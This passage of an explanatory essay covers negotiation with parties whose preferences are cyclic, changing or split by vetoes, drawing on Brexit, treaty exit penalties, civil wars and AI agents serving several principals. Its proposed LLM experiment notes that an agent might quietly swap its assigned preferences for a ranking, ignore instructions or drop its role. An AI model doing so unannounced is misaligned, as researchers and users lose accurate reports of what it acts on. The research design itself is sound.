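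A similar experiment with one language model could test inconsistency directly. Suppose a scripted opponent will sign any of three deals, X, Y or Z, and the talks start with one of them as the current deal. In each round, the opponent offers to replace X with Z, Z with Y, or Y with X. If the agent declines, the current deal takes effect and the talks end. Both sides pay a small fee each round, and they get nothing if no deal has taken effect after 20 rounds. The agent would be told that any deal, even after 20 fees, is better than none, so a bargaining range exists.

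The same model would play three kinds of agent.

| Agent's preferences | What it would do if it considered only the next swap |
|---|---|
| One ranking: X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z | Settle on X by the third round |
| Cyclic: X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | Accept every swap and never settle |
| Changing: a new ranking each round, with the deal just offered at the top | Accept every swap and never settle |

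The first two sets of instructions differ in only one comparison, so any difference in the results would be hard to attribute to the wording. The instructions would also state that each preference is strong enough to justify one more fee. To keep the third agent comparable, the researchers should restate the other agents' preferences in every round too.

Researchers could then change the rules to test why an inconsistent agent fails to settle. They could tell half the agents in advance how the opponent would respond and how their own rankings would change, to see whether foresight is enough to stop the swaps. In another version, the first deal the agent accepted would be final, which should greatly reduce any delay from cyclic preferences.

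A separate test could add a price to measure the terms agents agree on. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) offers a design to follow, with a known bargaining range of $225,000 to $235,000. When the parties could exchange only numbers, every language model acting as buyer opened at the bottom of the range, while people reliably settled near the middle. If inconsistent agents reached agreement as often as consistent ones but paid more, inconsistency would have changed only how the parties divided the gains.

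For each version, the researchers should report the agreement rate, the number of rounds and the share of the possible gains left after fees. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses similar measures for supply-chain talks and compares the models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds.

The main difficulty would be making sure that the agent acted on its assigned preferences. It might replace the cycle with a ranking without saying so, ignore the instructions, or drop its role as the customers in *Echoing* did. The researchers should therefore ask the agent to choose between each pair of deals before and after the talks, without an opponent. If an agent with cyclic instructions made consistent choices in this check, a quick settlement would not be evidence about cyclic preferences. Structured messages would reduce the risk of missing an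 agreement, and in *Echoing* they also reduced to 9% the share of conversations in which an agent dropped its role.

The experiment would also need more than the usual 100 trials per condition. If consistent agents failed to agree 13% of the time, the researchers would need about 230 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23%.

Even a clear result would apply most directly to preferences that come from a prompt. The cyclic preferences that researchers have measured in language models arise from training and are much rarer, at least in the most capable models. A follow-up could compare how a model negotiates over options for which it already has cyclic preferences with how it negotiates over options it ranks consistently. Using the same model for both would prevent differences in general ability from affecting the comparison.

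## Reaching a settlement with an inconsistent party

A remedy for one kind of inconsistency may not work for another. A penalty for reopening a deal can hold a party to the deal when its preferences change, but it does not help when a party's factions veto every deal, because there is no deal to reopen. Every remedy also has drawbacks, and a mediator can watch for early signs that a remedy is failing.

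| Problem | Remedy | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences in a group | Elimination in rounds, ending in a binding vote | A majority may have to live with a deal it would like to replace | Members campaign to rerun the vote |
| Changing preferences | Payment in advance | The payer loses leverage over the other side | The recipient keeps preparing to fight |
| Changing preferences | Penalty for reopening | A party may be stuck with terms that new facts have made bad | Likely successors say they will not pay |
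| Changing preferences | Ratification before signature | The other side learns what the home side would accept | Members who approved the text ask for changes |
| Vetoes | Side payment to the blocking faction | Blocking becomes profitable | Factions that had accepted the deal start objecting |
| Vetoes | Separate deals | An armed faction stays outside | Fighters leave the group that signed |
| Vetoes | Choosing who takes part | Excluded groups may fight on | Groups split to win seats |
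| Several owners of one AI system | A weighting rule agreed in advance | One owner may lose most of its influence | The losing owner tries to withdraw |

### Eliminating options in rounds

A group that votes yes or no on one deal at a time can reject every deal, as the House of Commons did over Brexit. In January 2019, two months before the indicative votes, Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian (2019) proposed another procedure in *Breaking the Brexit Impasse*. Every option with some minimum support goes on the agenda. Each member votes for one option, the one with the fewest votes drops out, and they vote again until two are left. The three economists repeated the proposal in Prospect's *How to find out what MPs really want* (2019) and suggested making the vote between the last two binding.

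Suppose an assembly of 100 members must choose between a lease, a sale and joint control.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Lease | Sale | Joint control |
| 35 | Sale | Lease | Joint control |
| 40 | Joint control | Lease | Sale |

The lease would beat the sale by 65 to 35 and joint control by 60 to 40. But if everyone votes for their favourite, the lease gets only 25 votes and drops out first, and the sale then beats joint control. The sale is the worst outcome for the 40 supporters of joint control, and they can prevent it by voting for the lease in the first round. The lease then gets 65 votes and goes on to win the final vote.

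The procedure therefore finds the majority winner only if enough members think ahead. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009) proved in *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* that it always finds that winner when voters behave strategically. A mediator who shortens the process may lose this guarantee. *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (2005), an earlier draft of the paper, shows that a group can miss the majority winner if it keeps only the top two options after the first round, stops as soon as one option has a majority, or replaces the repeated votes with a single ranked ballot.

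If everyone answered honestly, members could simply rank the options and compare them in pairs. But false answers can create a cycle where none exists. Suppose an assembly has seven members, and two, three and two of them hold the rankings in the table. If two of the three who favour the sale falsely rank the lease last, joint control appears to beat the lease by 4 to 3. The lease still beats the sale by 4 to 3, and the sale beats joint control by 5 to 2. If the group then breaks the cycle by giving three points to each member's first choice, two to the second and one to the third, the sale wins with 15 points to the lease's 14.

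Aidt and colleagues suggest a compromise for groups with both honest and tactical voters. Members rank the remaining options in every round, and the option that loses the most pairwise contests drops out. This finds the majority winner as long as members with different preferences are equally likely to vote tactically.

### What the procedure does with a cycle

In the earlier example, different majorities of the three factions preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose factions 1, 2 and 3 have 40, 35 and 25 votes, and each votes as a bloc. If each faction votes for its favourite, Z comes last and drops out, and X then beats Y by 65 to 35.

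If the factions look ahead, faction 2 votes for Z in the first round to avoid X, its least favorite deal. Faction 1 then expects Z, its own least favorite, to beat X in the final vote, so it votes for Y. X drops out, and Y beats Z by 75 to 25. No faction could do better by changing its vote.

In both cases, a majority would like to replace the winner. Sixty members prefer Z to X, and 65 prefer X to Y. No option beats every other by majority, so the result depends on the sizes of the factions and how far ahead they look. Only the binding final vote stops the cycle, as a penalty for reopening the deal would.

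The procedure can still exclude some bad outcomes. Bag and colleagues proved that when there is no majority winner and voters are strategic, the chosen option belongs to the "top cycle", the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. If continued fighting is a fourth option and a majority prefers each of the three deals to it, fighting is outside the top cycle and cannot win. In a damaging dispute, ruling out continued fighting may matter more than finding the best deal.

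Aidt and colleagues would not let anyone remove an option for being unfeasible. That rule makes the vote fair to members, but it causes a problem when an outside party must agree to the result, because the group could choose a deal that the outsider rejects. The outsider should therefore say before the vote which options it would accept. Aidt and colleagues also acknowledge that the result may not last if preferences change.

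Strange vote totals can come from members with consistent preferences, so a mediator should not take them as a sign of inconsistency. When the International Olympic Committee chose a host for the 2012 Games, Madrid's support fell from 32 votes in the second round to 31 in the third, even though another city had dropped out in between. The press concluded that voters had changed their minds. Bag and colleagues point out that tactical voters whose preferences stayed the same could have produced these totals.

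### Payments and penalties for changing preferences

As the broken-promise example showed, a party whose preferences may change can reassure its partner by handing over more at the start. If it has too little to give then, a deposit with a third party can make up the difference. With an even chance that A would later seize the second instalment, B would choose peace if it received the whole first instalment and could claim a deposit of just over 0.2 after a seizure. The deposit would compensate B enough to make peace worth the risk, though it would not deter A, which gains 1.5 by seizing B's half.

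A penalty can also change what the party does, but how large it must be depends on when it is due. On Tuesday, the hyperbolic discounter described earlier prefers to take 16 immediately, because the 30 due on Wednesday is worth only 15 to it that day. A fine of just over 1 for taking the 16, payable on Tuesday, would make it wait. A fine payable on Wednesday would have to exceed 2, because the delay halves its weight. On Monday the agent would agree to either fine, since it still plans to wait. Even an agent that wrongly expects to keep its plan has no reason to refuse, because it doesn't expect to pay.

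Penalties are harder to enforce against states. In November 2026, Britain and the EU agreed treaties as part of a "reset" of their relations. *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) describes the reset as a modest, partial reversal of the main features of the hard Brexit that the previous government negotiated. According to BriefTea's *UK-EU Treaties*, which summarises a BBC report, a side that leaves within ten years would have to pay to rebuild border facilities that the deal makes unnecessary.

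The next British government may not pay the exit penalty. Euronews' *UK-EU food deal carries exit penalty, legal text shows* (2026) reports that Reform UK and the Conservatives have both signalled they would consider unpicking the reset if they won the 2029 election. Nigel Farage, Reform's leader, has suggested he would refuse to pay, according to BriefTea. If a future government sees only a 40% chance of having to pay, the penalty deters it no more than a penalty 40% as large that it was sure to pay.

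Retaliation can back up a penalty that a party might otherwise ignore. Peers (2026), in *What happens if a UK government removes benefits from EU citizens*, considers a Reform proposal that would breach the older withdrawal agreement. The EU could take Britain to arbitration, and if Britain ignored the ruling, it could face fines and then possible retaliation. Unlike a fine, retaliation does not need the offender's cooperation. But it also hurts the side that retaliates if it interrupts trade that benefits both, so the threat may not be believable either.

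### Ratification before signature

If the home side votes on the final text before anyone signs, it can reject the text without breaking a promise. The negotiators then resume talks.

In the earlier example, A's legislature had a 60% chance of accepting a share of 0.55 and otherwise needed 0.68, so B's offer of 0.55 led to war 40% of the time. Suppose the legislature instead votes on 0.55 before the deal is signed, and B raises its offer to 0.68 if the vote fails. If the legislature votes honestly, there is no war, and A expects 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.68, or 0.602, instead of 0.53. B expects 0.398 instead of 0.39.

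B gains so little that tactical voting could easily ruin the arrangement. If a legislature willing to accept 0.55 always voted no to get 0.68, B would be left with 0.32 and would do better to return to its original gamble.

Early ratification also does not bind a later government. It is more useful if the opposition takes part in the vote, because a party that supported the text will find it harder to repudiate once it is in office.

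### Vetoes

In the earlier example of a hard-line faction, the hard-liners might not trust the moderates to pay for their consent. B can instead pay the hard-liners the 0.375 they need directly. This payment and the moderates' share together are still within what B would concede. B could pay in instalments that stop if fighting resumes, which gives the hard-liners a reason to keep the peace but requires them to trust B to keep paying.

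Separate deals can get the hard-liners to settle for less. Suppose B first gives the moderates 0.3 and they stop fighting. The hard-liners must now fight alone for the remaining 0.7, with a 20% chance of winning. They would still lose 0.1 by fighting and gain 0.125 in prestige, so fighting is worth 0.165 to them, less than half of what they needed before. B would concede up to 0.24 to avoid this smaller war, so a second deal is possible.

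The calculation assumes that the moderates' fighters leave the war with their leaders. If enough of them join the hard-liners instead, as some Moro rebels in the Philippines joined rival groups, a separate deal strengthens the faction that holds out.

The choice of who takes part in the talks can create or remove vetoes. Cunningham (2011), in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, found that civil wars with more veto players cause more casualties and lead to shorter periods of peace, but he argues that a well-designed peace process can still resolve them. A group that can restart the war by itself has a veto even without a seat, so leaving it out is risky. Other groups gain a veto if they get a seat and every participant must consent, so it might be better to consult them without requiring their approval.

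Both choices can divide the parties further, as the mediator's choice of representative did in Burundi. A mediator can leave rebel leaders less tempted to split their groups for extra seats by allocating seats according to the forces each group had before the talks were announced.

### AI systems that act for several people

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The designers of an AI system with two principals might give each principal's interests a fixed weight. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that fixed weights can be worse for both principals when their beliefs differ.

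In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. An equal split would give them only 20 each. An earlier paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), proved that no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

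The robot's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Desai and colleagues proved that every such policy multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that the principal had assigned to what the robot has since observed. Principals whose predictions prove right therefore gain influence. If all the principals share the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed.

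To an outsider, this can look like inconsistency. Suppose an agent buys supplies for Alice and Bob, who value two contracts as follows.

| Contract | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 10 | 2 |
| Low price | 4 | 10 |

On Monday Alice's and Bob's weights are equal, so fast delivery scores 6, low price scores 7, and the agent favours low price. On Tuesday the government publishes an inflation figure. Alice thought there was an 80% chance that it would be above 3%, and Bob thought 40%. Neither thinks the figure affects the value of the contracts. If it is above 3%, Alice's weight becomes two-thirds and Bob's one-third. Fast delivery then scores 7.33 and low price scores 6, so the agent switches to favouring fast delivery.

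The agent's principals had good reason to want the reversal, even though the supplier sees it follow news that seems irrelevant. If the figure is 3% or lower, Bob's weight rises to three-quarters and the agent stays with low price. By their own estimates, Alice expects 8.8 from this policy and Bob 6.8, compared with 7 and 6 from choosing a contract by coin toss. The supplier could test for real inconsistency by asking the agent on Monday what it would choose after each possible figure. An agent following this policy would keep to its answers.

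Desai and colleagues also observed such a reversal in a simulation. One principal believed that the agent's moves always succeeded, and the other believed that they failed 20% of the time. They wanted the agent to reach different goals. The agent first headed for the second principal's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the first principal's. If the weights had started equal, the second principal's weight would have fallen to about 14% by then (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, and 0.17/1.17 ≈ 0.14).

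The second principal's expected reward fell sharply at that point. Desai and colleagues warn that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell note that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after the agent settles their implicit bets. Their model does not include principals who can interfere with the agent after they build it. An outside party that signs a deal with such an agent should therefore find out whether the losing principal could cancel it.

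### Fair rules that produce inconsistent rankings

A designer might instead have the agent choose whatever a standard theory of fair bargaining recommends. Many such theories require symmetry, meaning that parties in identical positions get equal outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) restates a known result that no symmetric rule can come from rankings that satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

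Suppose the agent can give a prize to Alice or to Bob, or toss a coin for it. A symmetric rule requires equal expected outcomes, so the agent strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain result. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot have this preference, because the value of a coin toss is the average of its two results and cannot exceed both. If the agent applies the rule again after Alice wins the toss, it will want another toss. A binding commitment to the result of the first toss prevents this, as it does for human factions that settle a dispute by lottery.

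Peitler and Schlag propose another rule for bargaining. The agent considers only options that everyone finds at least as good as having no agreement. It scores each person's outcome from 0 for no agreement to 1 for that person's best option in this set, then ranks the options by their total scores. The ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms for any fixed set of options, but it can change when the set does.

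For example, suppose Alice and Bob both value having no agreement at 0. Deal P is worth 10 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and deal Q is worth 6 to Alice and 7 to Bob. The agent scores P at 1 + 4/7, or 1.57, and Q at 0.6 + 1, or 1.6, so it picks Q. Now someone adds deal R, worth 0 to Alice and 14 to Bob. Bob's best outcome has doubled, so his scores for P and Q halve. P now gets 1.29, Q gets 1.1 and R gets 1, so the agent picks P. An opponent who prefers P could obtain it by offering R, which the agent would not accept. Fixing the list of options before the talks would prevent this.

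### When stronger commitments make conflict worse

Many of these remedies rely on binding promises, but when parties can bind themselves more easily, the risk of incompatible demands can also increase, as the first section noted. Clifton adds that greater credibility could encourage parties to make threats more often.

Suppose the parties in the earlier example of incompatible vows would normally settle at 0.6, but A can vow to accept no less than 0.65 and B can vow to concede no more than 0.55. If only one vow holds, they settle at the figure in that vow. If both hold, they fight, and A gets 0.5. Vowing therefore gets A 0.05 more if B is not bound and 0.05 less if B is, so A expects to gain from it whenever it thinks B is less than 50% likely to be bound.

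Now suppose each side thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will make a vow. Both sides then make one. They fight in a quarter of cases if vows hold half the time, and in every case if vows always hold.

This objection applies more to commitments about demands than to commitments to keep an agreement. A penalty for leaving a treaty is safe because both sides have already accepted the terms. Early ratification is riskier, because if two legislatures each approve their own preferred text and rule out changes, they have made incompatible commitments. The negotiators should therefore agree on one text before either legislature votes.

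Conditional commitments can also reduce the danger. A could vow to hold out for 0.65 unless B has made an incompatible vow, in which case A would accept 0.6. If B's vow has a matching condition, the two avoid the fight. They could still disagree about the fallback, so Clifton suggests adding further levels of bargaining.

Another proposal he discusses is to give an AI system a "surrogate goal". The system would respond in the same way to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, and a threat against what its overseer really values. An opponent could then threaten the harmless act instead, and nobody would suffer much if it carried out the threat. But the opponent has to believe that the harmless threat will work just as well, which is hard to establish if it cannot verify the system's goals.
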